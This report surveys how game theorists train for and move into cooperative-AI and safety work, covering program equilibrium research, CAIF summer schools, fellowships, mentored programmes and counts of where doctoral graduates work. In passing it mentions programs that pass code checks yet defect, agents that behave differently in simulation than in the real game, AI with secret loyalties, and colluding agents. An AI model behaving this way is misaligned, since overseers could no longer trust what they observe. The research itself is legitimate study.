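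In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The oldest solution is to submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But one extra space in either copy's code stops them from cooperating, as Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld also recalled a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As far as Oesterheld remembered, the winner contained the words they were searching for but defected anyway.

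In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of these simulations cooperates outright. The program that ran it copies the cooperation, each program further up the chain does the same, and both players get 3. Without the small e, the two programs would simulate each other for ever. If e is 0.05, a chain has 20 runs on average and goes past 100 in about 0.6 per cent of cases.

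Suppose one player submits a program that always defects. She gets 5 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 when it simulates her. Her average payoff is 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is no better than 3 if e is at most 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose e is 0.4 and the opponent cooperates at random 90 per cent of the time. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. The opponent gets 0.9 × 0.94 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.94 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.06 × 1, or about 3.01, slightly more than the 3 she would get by always cooperating. In general, an opponent who cooperates with probability q gets 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q². With these payoffs, e must be at most 1/3 to deter occasional defection, because the opponent's payoff then rises all the way to q = 1 and she can't do better than full cooperation.

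Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The chance 1 − e that the simulation continues has the same role as γ, the weight that a player puts on the next round. A very small e deters defection better but makes the chain of simulations longer, which could take a lot of computation if every run involves a large AI model.

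All this assumes that each player has the code the opponent will really use and can run it. The opponent's program must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide on donations. A charity that keeps its code secret can't cooperate in this way.

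On the other hand, a program can simulate its opponent without anyone having to understand the opponent's code. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such a proof may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, whereas a simulation only has to run it.

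Their own contribution begins with games of three or more players. With two opponents to simulate, each run of the original program starts 2 − 2e new runs on average. For e = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the simulations would multiply. Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, doesn't always help. In one of their games, everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate, and if player 2 alone defects she gets 11. Suppose player 3 responds by defecting too, and player 1 fines player 2. Player 2 then gets only 5, which deters her. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees her defect, player 1 can't tell whether she defected first or was punishing player 3.

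Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program reads the list until it finds a number below e, and the count of numbers read determines how many rounds it simulates. Before simulating the others, it removes numbers from the front of the list. Each simulation therefore has fewer rounds left than the one that started it, so the process ends. A program can use the whole history of play to identify which program defected first.

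With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could force her down to. Without it, they still sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but Cooper and colleagues also prove that no program of this kind can then sustain every outcome that the fragile exact-copy method can.

Nobody has formally defined the robustness that these programs are meant to have. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found this strange. In an earlier interview with Filan, Oesterheld conceded that new ways to reach good equilibria often mean more equilibria overall, which makes it harder for the players to settle on one.

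### How many students, and what they learned

The course websites give no enrolment figures. Waterloo's timetable lists nineteen papers and each student presents one or two, so as a rough estimate the class probably had between ten and nineteen students. Princeton planned two debate panels a week for ten weeks, with three to five students on each panel. Every student had to join two panels, so the course had room for 30 to 50 people. Some of them were surely not doctoral students in economics and computation, and some may not have been doctoral students at all.

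CAIF mentions four past participants: a doctoral student in economics, a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a lecturer in computer science. It chose them to show that people of any background can apply, so they don't indicate the usual mix of participants. Participants receive a certificate of completion, but CAIF doesn't publish a completion rate or any record of what participants did next.

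A syllabus doesn't show whether students did the reading, or whether a game theorist could train a model after two weeks of classes on human feedback. Students who choose such a course are also likely to be interested in safety already, so even if many of them later took safety jobs, that wouldn't prove the course was the reason. At Princeton, the audience scored the paper from 1 to 10 before and after each debate. A change in score shows that the debaters were persuasive, but not necessarily that anyone learned something. The students' project reports would be much better evidence of learning.

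## Summer schools, fellowships and research visits

Students can also train outside their degrees. A summer school lasts less than a week, a mentored research programme about three months, and a fellowship up to three years. CAIF runs or funds most of the programmes described here, and many people are involved in several of them.

### The summer school from London to Toronto

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) held its first summer school in London in July 2023, for around 50 early-career researchers, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). CAIF accepted applications from anyone over 18 and expected only a basic grounding in AI and its mathematics. If too many people applied, it would give priority to graduate students, people with the strongest evidence of interest in the field, and people from under-represented backgrounds.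 Conitzer, Foerster and Shah gave lectures.

The second school ran from 19 to 23 June 2024 in Santa Cruz, California. Most of the 46 participants had just started a doctorate in a related topic or hoped to start one soon, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Several of the speakers listed in the foundation's *Summer School 2024* would have been familiar to a student of economics and computation. They included Shah, who returned; Joseph Halpern of Cornell, who works on game theory and reasoning about knowledge; and Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon, who combines game theory with machine learning for uses such as security.

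That year CAIF judged applicants on their potential for impact, engagement with cooperative AI, career stage, sense of which problems matter most, and likely contribution to the group. It kept the same criteria for 2025, when over 65 people came to Marlow, west of London. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* advertised lectures from the "foundations" to the "frontiers" of the field and listed sociology and economics among the disciplines it wanted. CAIF also reached social choice theorists through Marcus Pivato of the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne, who forwarded Bieńkiewicz's call, *Cooperative AI Summer School (9th-13th July, Marlow, England, UK)*, to an online group called sc4ai.

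The 2026 school, in Toronto, was smaller and harder to get into. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026*, applicants had to submit something they had written in the previous two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. This could be a published paper, a blog post or a course essay, so a student from a seminar like Larson's could have submitted a project report. The foundation directed people without such writing to its online course.

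| Year | Place | Participants | Student fee | Minimum for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | About 50 | £249 | Basic grounding in AI and mathematics |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz | 46 | $350 | Study or work in or close to the field |
| 2025 | Marlow | Over 65 | £250 | Demonstrated interest and a good record for their career stage |
| 2026 | Toronto | 45 | £275 | Written work on the subject |

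The fee covers a hotel room and most meals, and CAIF waives it for people whose university or employer can't pay. In 2025 and 2026, CAIF also offered bursaries for travel and visas. Participants get a certificate but no academic credit.

Students in neighbouring fields have had other short events to attend. A British doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI held a school in London in the same week as CAIF's first school. Over sixty people attended, and the talks covered computational social choice and possible threats from AI to humankind, according to STAI CDT (2023). In June 2024 CAIF sponsored SIOE's *AI Bootcamp* (2024), a one-day introduction to AI methods and alignment before an economics conference in Chicago.

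### A lecture and a poster in Marlow

Kate Larson lectured in Marlow on cooperative game theory, the study of groups that form coalitions and share what they earn. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that she covered whether any members of a coalition would rather leave and form another, and whether each member's share reflects their contribution.

The two can conflict. Suppose three companies' AI agents are negotiating over deliveries. Company A owns the only warehouse, and B and C each own a van. The warehouse and one van earn 80, and a second van adds nothing. If B gets any share, A and C have less than 80 between them and would do better to leave together. Likewise, if C gets any share, A and B would do better to leave together. The only stable division therefore gives A all 80.

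The Shapley value, a standard measure of contribution, gives a different answer. Each participant's share is the average of what they add on joining, across all six orders in which the three could join. B adds 80 only if A has already joined and C has not, which happens in one of the six orders, so B's share is 80/6, or about 13. C's share is the same, and A's is about 53. This division is arguably fairer, but A and either van owner could still gain by leaving together. Anyone who designs agents to negotiate for people has to decide whether fairness or stability matters more.

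Participants also met lecturers in open office hours, gave short talks on their own research, and used the online tool Pol.is to vote on one another's statements about cooperative AI. They broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautiously cooperative and not overly trusting, but disagreed about whether the systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate.

Manuela Chacon-Chamorro, a doctoral student, described the week in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025), a post from two days after the school ended. She wrote that she presented a poster on resilience in groups of AI agents with partly conflicting interests. She had already defined and measured resilience in a paper. The next steps were to work out what makes agents behave resiliently and then to design agents that do.

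On the last day, Chacon-Chamorro's team had to find a way to measure whether an agent is truthful, and proposed looking at what it leaves out. For example, an agent selling a used car might answer every question accurately without mentioning faulty brakes. She points out that an agent may omit something for strategic reasons, for safety reasons or by accident, so an evaluator has to detect the omission and work out the reason for it. She went home with new collaborations and a stronger sense of community. This is only one person's enthusiastic account, and she wrote it too early to show whether the collaborations lasted.

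### The winning project in Toronto

In the second half of the Toronto school, each team wrote a theoretical, experimental or policy research proposal and then looked for weaknesses in it. One proposal asked how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents. Another asked how well language models can predict people's preferences when voting on their behalf, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026).

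Nathaniel Sauerberg, Matīss Apinis, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the prize for best project with a proposal on safe Pareto improvements, Sauerberg's usual subject. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player better off.

Suppose two AI agents are bargaining, and each makes a high or a low demand. If both demands are low, each agent gets 5. If only one is high, the agent that made it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both are high, the talks collapse and both get 0. In one equilibrium the first agent makes the low demand, and in another the second agent does. Nobody knows in advance which will happen, or whether both will make high demands.

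Suppose each agent can also hire a lawyer, which raises that agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. Hiring one is better whatever the other agent does, so both hire lawyers and every payoff falls by 2. If both promise not to hire lawyers, every payoff rises by 2 and the bargaining problem is otherwise unchanged. If they then bargain just as they would have before, each is better off by 2 without their having to agree on who should give way, even if the talks collapse.

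*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises like this one, where anyone who observes the game can detect a breach. The paper uses the term "disarmament" for a promise not to use certain actions. The proofs rely on assumptions about players' behavior, including that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. This seems reasonable for an agent that responds only to payoffs, but a language model might also respond to the description of the game, and then the guarantee could fail.

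In Toronto the team studied bargaining between agents with imperfect information, and asked whether changing what the agents know could produce a safe Pareto improvement. A few days is enough time to pose such a question well but probably not to answer it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) names eight people who won prizes or honourable mentions in Toronto. Sauerberg, Apinis, Agrawal and Claude Formanek are CAIF doctoral fellows, and Joseph Low and Oscar Duys had just finished the Cape Town research fellowship. So at least six of the eight had already been through another programme that CAIF supports. Adding up the numbers from different programmes is therefore risky, because the same person may be counted several times.

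### The doctoral fellowship and its terms

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned a fellowship in 2023, put it on hold that year, and launched it in autumn 2024. It chose 16 fellows for 2025 from 177 applications (9 per cent), and 14 in the next round from 240 (6 per cent). CAIF's annual report for 2024 gives 150 applications for the 2025 round, which would make the rate 11 per cent. The 177 figure is probably the better one, because CAIF later described the 240 applications as a 35 per cent increase, which matches 177 but not 150.

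Applicants send a CV, a two-page research proposal and two reference letters, and answer a few short questions. CAIF's staff screen the applications, and outside researchers help assess them. In the first round, only 30 per cent of applications passed the initial assessment as relevant and of high quality. Roughly one in three of those who passed got a place.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) generally doesn't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, so the original off-switch game, which has a single robot and a single human, would be a poor topic for a game theorist's proposal. Agrawal's poster in Toronto was on a version with several agents, which fits much better. CAIF is also less interested in agents that all share the same goal, and in theory whose assumptions are so restrictive that the results are unlikely to apply to real AI systems. Many good theory papers in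 economics and computation make assumptions of that kind, so applicants from the field probably need to explain why their results would still hold without them.

All the 2026 fellows get yearly budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel money for CAIF's events. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* also lists early access to the latest AI models where available. The best applicants, whom CAIF calls scholars, also get living support that raises their income to as much as $40,000 a year, so a student with a stipend of $25,000 would get another $15,000. The benefits last up to three years, as long as the student keeps working on cooperative AI.

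The first round had more generous terms, as the Cooperative AI Foundation also offered to pay tuition for students who needed it. Eight of the 16 fellows in that round got full funding. In 2026 the scholars came from the top 1 per cent of applicants, which means two or three people if taken literally. For most fellows, the award is now worth more as research money and contacts than as income.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open to applications from current and prospective doctoral students until 20 December 2026. It offers access to a community of researchers and budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing.

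### How many fellows came from game theory or social choice

The table sorts the 30 fellows by whether their biographies in CAIF's announcements mention game theory, mechanism design, social choice, or economics and computation. Fellows in the first row list one of these fields as part of their current research or research interests. Those in the second row mention one only as past study, past work or a side interest. Economics alone doesn't count, and neither does research on several agents learning together.

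| Game theory or social choice in the biography | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current research | 6 (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Berker, Blair, Sauerberg, Tewolde) | 2 (Fragkia, Letcher) |
| Past study, past work or side interest | 2 (Cornelisse, Freedman) | 2 (Agrawal, Si) |
| Not mentioned | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The rule depends on how people describe themselves, and some cases are close. Michelle Si works on consensus, which most people would call social choice, but her biography mentions the field only through an internship. Alistair Letcher is in the first row because he lists "(reverse) game theory", usually another name for mechanism design, though he works mainly on reinforcement learning. Niklas Lauffer has published on game theory but doesn't mention it in his biography. Moving any one of them would change the totals by one.

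On this count, eight of the 30 fellows work in game theory or social choice, and most of the rest come from machine learning or from research on how people use computers. The fall from six in the first cohort to two in the second may be due to chance. If the eight had been distributed at random among the 30 places, six or more would have landed in the first cohort about 15 per cent of the time. CAIF doesn't publish the backgrounds of unsuccessful applicants, so it is unclear whether fewer game theorists applied in the second round or the same number applied with less success.

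Some fellows were already well established in the field when they were chosen, and the fellowship let them continue their work. Chandler Smith was a research engineer at CAIF, and Tianyi Qiu had worked with Anthropic and CHAI.

### Three months with a mentor

In a mentored research programme, a student works on a project with an experienced researcher, usually away from the student's own university. MATS, which places early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, is the most common such programme among the 30 CAIF fellows. Six of them have taken part, including Aashiq Muhamed, who did so twice.

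The Cooperative AI Foundation paid $34,147 for two scholars to attend MATS in 2024 and 2025 under Max Kleiman-Weiner, according to the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power a language model agent has, and tested it in several environments. Zora Che studied how accurately language models judge their own knowledge and that of other models, which matters when someone has to decide which of several conflicting answers to trust. Both were still working on their projects in July 2025, in an extension phase meant to lead to published papers.

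PIBBSS is a research initiative that compares intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. In 2025, with CAIF's support, it added a cooperative AI track for up to six people to its fellowship. It listed game theory first among suitable backgrounds, ahead of behavioural economics, network science and several social sciences. Fellows would get $3,000 a month for three months, and another $1,000 a month for housing if they had to move. PIBBSS also offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant, which suggests it didn't expect enough suitable people to find the programme on their own.

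Aron Vallinder's project, mentored by Edward Hughes, shows what a game theorist might do at PIBBSS. He studied whether habits of cooperation develop and last in populations of language model agents that play economic games. One of these was the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, the pot grows, and everyone gets an equal share. With four players and a pot that doubles, each dollar contributed earns the group two dollars but returns only 50 cents to the contributor. Purely selfish players would therefore contribute nothing, but Vallinder had to run the language models to find out what they would do over many generations.

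The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London-based charity that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, runs a summer research fellowship. The fellowship fits this field unusually well because safe Pareto improvements are one of CLR's main research topics. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni argues that these improvements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. He also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make early commitments that rule out such improvements.

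The newest programme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, which ran for three months and ended in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa organized it and accepted ten fellows, about one in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil. The organizers wanted to attract researchers who struggle to get visas for Britain or the United States. In their funding request on Manifund, they estimated the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend of about $9,400 (46 per cent). The stipend is close to what PIBBSS paid for the same length of time.

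Conitzer was one of the eight mentors named in CAIF's account. Akash Kundu, one of the fellows, worked on similarity-based cooperation, in which an agent learns only how similar the other agent is to itself and cooperates if the two are similar enough. This requirement is less strict than that of the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Low and Duys built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. The programme ended with a showcase at the University of Cape Town for more than 80 guests.

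Two of CAIF's doctoral fellows helped to run the programme, Ratip Emin Berker as an assistant mentor and Formanek as a research manager. Doctoral students seldom get to supervise other people's research, and the experience is useful for jobs in both universities and safety nonprofits.

### Nathaniel Sauerberg's route

Sauerberg studied mathematics and computer science at Carleton College before his doctorate in Texas. By January 2025 he had been a summer research fellow at CLR, a visiting scholar at FOCAL and a scholar at MATS, and had become one of CAIF's first doctoral fellows.

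Surrogate goals, an early version of his topic, date from 2016, when Caspar Oesterheld proposed them while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The idea is to make an AI agent care about something worthless as much as about what really matters, so that an extortionist threatens the worthless thing instead. Oesterheld later moved to FOCAL. Sauerberg and Oesterheld released their joint paper on 1 May 2025 and revised it that November.

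Sauerberg then presented his research in March 2026 in the first of CAIF's seminars by fellows, which the foundation announced as *Safe Pareto Improvements* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). In August he presented the joint paper as a poster in Toronto. The poster was a runner-up for the poster prize, and he won the project prize for a proposal on the same topic.

One programme can help with the next. A mentor can write one of the two reference letters that CAIF asks for, and a project can become the written work that the 2026 summer school required. A visit can also lead to a co-author, although Sauerberg's biographies don't show when his visits took place or how he and Oesterheld began to work together.

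But his record can't show how much any one programme contributed. Selectors at each stage could see what he had already done, and someone with his interests and ability might well have written the same papers after one visit or none. He is also still a student, so his route shows how training accumulates but not yet what job it leads to.

### What a survey of participants can show

CAIF surveyed participants after the 2024 summer school, and 74 per cent reported that it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) repeats the figure, but neither it nor the annual report gives a response rate. If all 46 participants answered, 34 reported feeling more motivated, but if only 23 answered, the number could be 17, or 37 per cent of the school. People who enjoyed the week were probably more likely to reply.

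Even with a full response, a rise in motivation would not show that participants went on to careers in the field. Tilli accepts that it is too early to judge long-term results and describes the impact report as mainly an account of what CAIF has done and why.

The survey also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the school from the effect of choosing motivated people. The obvious comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and there are such applicants because, by 2024, CAIF had received many more applications than it had places two years in a row. If, for example, 60 per cent of participants and 50 per cent of the near misses worked in the field three years later, the school's effect would be closer to 10 percentage points than to 60.

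One year's school would be too small to show even that. With 46 people in each group, a gap of 10 points or more would appear by chance about a third of the time if the school had no effect. The four schools together had roughly 206 places, and with that many people in each group, such a gap would appear by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The participants would still have been slightly stronger applicants than the near misses, unless CAIF filled its last few places by lottery.

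## How many graduates went where

Nobody keeps a register of where doctoral graduates in economics and computation find work, so the best evidence is the lists that advisers publish of their former students. Tim Roughgarden, a game theorist at Columbia University, and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard together had 27 doctoral graduates on their lists in August 2026. One worked at a safety nonprofit and one at a frontier lab. Nearly all the others were professors or worked for other companies.

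### The coding rule

With numbers this small, one generous decision can double a total, so the rule has to be fixed before the counting starts. Everyone whom an adviser lists as a doctoral graduate counts once, under the job that the adviser gives. There are five categories:

- University: any academic post, including a postdoctoral one.
- Safety nonprofit: any role.
- Frontier lab: any role. "Google" counts only if the adviser specifies Google DeepMind.
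- Other company: any other business.
- Unknown: the adviser gives no job.

A government institute would need a sixth category, but none of the 27 works for one.

The count excludes advisers' former postdocs because they earned their doctorates elsewhere, and some would appear twice if their doctoral advisers' lists were added later. Roughgarden has 12 former postdocs and Procaccia has nine, and neither adviser lists any of them at a safety nonprofit or a frontier lab. Including them would raise the total from 27 people to 48 and lower the share in those two categories from 7 to 4 per cent.

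### Twenty-seven graduates of two advisers

| Job listed in August 2026 | Roughgarden's graduates, 2009–2024 | Procaccia's graduates, 2016–2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Safety nonprofit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier lab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other company | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 27 |

Eric Neyman, who finished in 2024, is at the Alignment Research Center, and Rishi Gupta, who finished in 2016, is at Anthropic.

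Nine of Procaccia's 11 graduates are professors, compared with four of Roughgarden's 16. Because the two groups differ so much, their average depends mostly on which advisers are included. Even if the 27 graduates were a random sample of the field, one person in 27 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.1 to 19 per cent.

How Google is classified affects the counts more than any other coding decision. Six of Roughgarden's graduates work there, and he doesn't list any of them at Google DeepMind. Counting all six as frontier lab employees would raise his total from one to seven. That would probably be a mistake, because Google also hires game theorists for its advertising business. For example, a Cornell doctoral student who works on auctions has interned twice on Google's Market Algorithms team.

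### Jobs at frontier labs and safety work elsewhere

Someone who joins a frontier lab may never work on safety, because labs also employ people to make models more capable, run computers and sell products. Each graduate's role therefore needs to be coded separately from the employer, as safety, something else or not stated. Neyman is a researcher at an organization devoted to safety, so his role counts as safety. Roughgarden gives only Gupta's employer, so Gupta's role is "not stated". By this stricter measure, the two lists contain one confirmed safety job.

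Sorting graduates by employer can also miss safety work. At least four of the nine Procaccia graduates who are professors have written about alignment or the risks of interacting AI systems. They include Haghtalab and Shah, who co-wrote the report on multi-agent risks, and Paul Gölz, now at Cornell. Gölz, Haghtalab and her student Kunhe Yang wrote a paper applying distortion, the loss of welfare in the playground and clinic example, to language models. They found that the usual training on human feedback can badly misrepresent what users want on average.

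The fourth is Daniel Halpern, whose post at Toronto is marked 2027 on Procaccia's *Alumni* page. He and his co-authors treated training on human feedback as a social choice problem. Unlike an election, which picks a winner or ranks a few candidates, this training has to produce a formula that can score any answer a model might give. They showed that current methods of combining people's preferences into such a formula lack some basic properties that social choice theorists expect of a voting rule, and they proposed alternatives.

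If these four count along with Neyman, five of the 27 have done some work on safety. But a paper or two is much weaker evidence of a safety career than a full-time job, so any count that combines the two should be labeled as such.

### Core and adjacent graduates

The count so far includes everyone on the two lists, but some of Roughgarden's students wrote theses about other parts of computer science. Ten of the 16 thesis titles are clearly about game theory, mechanism design or social choice. Neyman's title, "Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology", is less clear, but the thesis is partly about rewarding experts for honest forecasts, which is mechanism design. Including Neyman, there are 11 core graduates.

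William Brown's thesis, on learning when others adapt their behaviour, fits the adjacent group best. He is now a research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect. The other four titles are about topics such as clustering, data structures and networks.

| Roughgarden's graduates included | University | Safety nonprofit | Frontier lab | Other company | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
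| Core only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Core and adjacent | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Everyone | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 16 |

Adding the adjacent graduate therefore changes only the number at other companies. Neither narrower count includes Gupta, the one frontier lab employee, because Gupta's thesis was on network analysis, algorithm selection and interaction design. Titles are only a rough guide to what a thesis covers, so someone who read all 16 might classify one or two people differently.

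Procaccia gives no thesis titles. None of his graduates is at a safety nonprofit or a frontier lab, so sorting them by thesis could only reduce the total. Neyman would be one of at most 22 core graduates.

Other adjacent graduates come from outside the field's usual groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists Adam Gleave, a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, as the founder of FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Gleave showed that an AI player can make its opponent fail by behaving in a seemingly random way, a result close to game theory. Counting him would raise the number at safety nonprofits from one to two. But he is easy to find because he founded such an organization, and it would be unfair to add him without every other adjacent graduate of the same period. Even a complete list from this center would raise the share without revealing anything about students of auctions or voting,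 because the center attracts students who already want to work on safety.

The table leaves out Vincent Conitzer's graduates, who would be an obvious addition, because too few of their jobs are known. In May 2025 the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database that accepts submissions from the public, listed eight of them, seven from Duke between 2009 and 2020 and one from Carnegie Mellon in 2023, but it doesn't record jobs. Two of the eight appear in other people's biographies from December 2025, Yuan Deng as having supervised an intern at Google and Lirong Xia as hosting a postdoc at Rutgers. With the other six unknown, the total for all three advisers could be anywhere from two to eight people at safety nonprofits or frontier labs, out of 35, which is too wide a range to be useful.

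### Job-market profiles

A wider sample comes from the one-page profiles of candidates for junior faculty posts that SIGecom, the field's professional society and the organizer of the EC conference, publishes every year. Each profile includes a few keywords. *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2026* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2025) presents 41 candidates. Only Yang lists "AI alignment", only Natalie Collina of the University of Pennsylvania lists "trustworthy AI", and nobody lists "AI safety". Twelve candidates list some form of mechanism design.

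The previous year's collection, *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2025* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2024), has 40 candidates. Two of them, Halpern and Soroush Ebadian, list "AI alignment", and another lists "responsible AI". Three people appear in both collections, which together cover 78 people. Of these, three (4 per cent) list alignment, and five (6 per cent) list alignment or one of the two broader terms.

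Keywords miss some relevant research. In the 2026 profiles, Collina and two other candidates also discuss alignment in their summaries or paper titles. With Yang, that makes four of 41, or 10 per cent. Collina studies when people and AI agents with different aims learn to cooperate, and when AI agents learn to collude in ways that existing law may not cover. Suho Shin works on delegation, including to language models whose aims may differ from the user's. Yichi Zhang designs payments that reward real effort from people who provide feedback for training AI. Because nobody can check every answer, Zhang compares each person's answers with those of others.

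Andreas Haupt, who is co-writing a textbook on machine learning from human preferences, would also count on a looser reading. His profile lists four doctoral advisers: the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Eric Maskin, the computer scientist David Parkes, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who has also co-written with him. So Haupt is another case of co-advising between economics and AI safety.

Someone has to read each profile and judge whether the work is about AI safety, and two careful readers' counts could easily differ by a few people. Searching the profiles for the word "safety" would find Alireza Fallah's work on contracts with safety inspections, which isn't specifically about AI. Searching only the keywords would miss Meena Jagadeesan, a 2025 candidate with a paper on how safety and performance together affect competition between companies that train language models.

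Graduates who apply only to companies or nonprofits also have no reason to submit a profile, so the share interested in safety could be higher among all graduates than among the profiled candidates. The candidates come from more than one graduating class, since 11 of the 41 in the 2026 collection had theses dated 2024 or earlier. Candidates interested in alignment also don't necessarily take jobs at safety organizations. Halpern listed alignment as a keyword and became a professor.

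### Old jobs, chosen advisers and unfinished doctorates

Advisers usually list a graduate's current job, which may not be the first. Gupta finished in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, so his job there can't have been his first. His move can't be credited to doctoral training the way a job straight after the thesis might be. The same lists wouldn't show that a graduate had spent two years at a safety nonprofit before becoming a professor. Some entries may also be out of date. Roughgarden's list still has one former student at "Facebook", which was renamed Meta in 2021.

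The two advisers are not a random sample either. Both have taught at very strong departments, which may help graduates get jobs at leading AI companies as well as professorships. Without Roughgarden's students, the sample would include no one at a safety nonprofit or frontier lab. To get a fair sample, a researcher would choose from a list of all advisers in the field before learning where their students had gone.

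Timing is the most serious limitation. Someone who started a doctorate in 2021, when training for safety work was just beginning, would normally finish in 2026, but the latest graduates on either list finished in 2025, so hardly any of the 27 could have had this training from the start. The table is therefore best read as a baseline of where graduates went before such training was common. The students with the most safety training, such as those at Conitzer's laboratory, are mostly too recent to appear.

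Detecting a change from this baseline will take many more graduates. Suppose 4 per cent of the earlier graduates went to safety nonprofits and the new training raised this to 15 per cent. A researcher would need about 110 graduates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Procaccia has averaged roughly one graduate a year. At that rate, ten advisers would need about a decade to produce one group.

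### Safety researchers whom employer counts miss

Another approach is to count how many staff members of safety organizations came from economics and computation. Ben Plaut, a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that counting the staff of safety organizations significantly underestimates how many people work on safety. Many researchers, especially at universities, spend most or all of their time on the subject without using the label "safety" or belonging to an organization that does.

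Plaut accepted that some employees of safety organizations are overcounted because they do other work, but he expected the undercount to be larger. He thought one published staff figure for his own center was far too low and estimated that the equivalent of 18 full-time technical staff worked on safety there. He also pointed to missing Chinese groups, some of which explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

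Plaut's objection is credible because he knows academic safety research at first hand, though he offers no figure for the field as a whole. The objection also applies to the coding rule used here. Plaut does safety research full time, but on his doctoral adviser's list he would count under "university", just like a professor who studies only auctions.

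## Career histories in frontier labs, safety nonprofits and universities

A few graduates have published enough dates to show when they moved into safety work. Caspar Oesterheld and Niklas Lauffer worked on safety for their doctorates. Eric Neyman tried safety work as an intern during his doctorate, and Ben Plaut began it two years after finishing his.

### Caspar Oesterheld at Redwood Research

Oesterheld was working on surrogate goals, a safety problem, in 2016, before he joined Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. He was still a student there in October 2023, when Filan (2023) interviewed him about how AI systems with different aims might avoid pointless conflict.

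By August 2026, Caspar Oesterheld had completed his doctorate and become a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, according to MATS's page on him. He studies how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, so that people have to judge the arguments instead. Arguably, one such question is whether a safety method will still work on much more capable models. He has done much of this work with Anthropic, a frontier lab, though a count by employer would list him only under nonprofits.

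MATS doesn't date either step, but Oesterheld's posts on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use, give a rough idea of when his subject changed. His posts from 2021 to January 2023 are theoretical pieces on decision theory and forecasting. In December 2024 he released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone has predicted an agent's choice before the agent makes it. He released a broader dataset on conceptual reasoning in November 2025.

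He has also mentored researchers for MATS, PIBBSS and the Center on Long-Term Risk, so a game theory student who joins one of these programmes may work with someone who moved from the same field into AI safety a few years earlier.

### Eric Neyman and the Alignment Research Center

Neyman once described himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as a Columbia student "specializing in mechanism design". He had a paper at EC every year from 2021 to 2023, a strong record for someone planning to become a professor of economics and computation.

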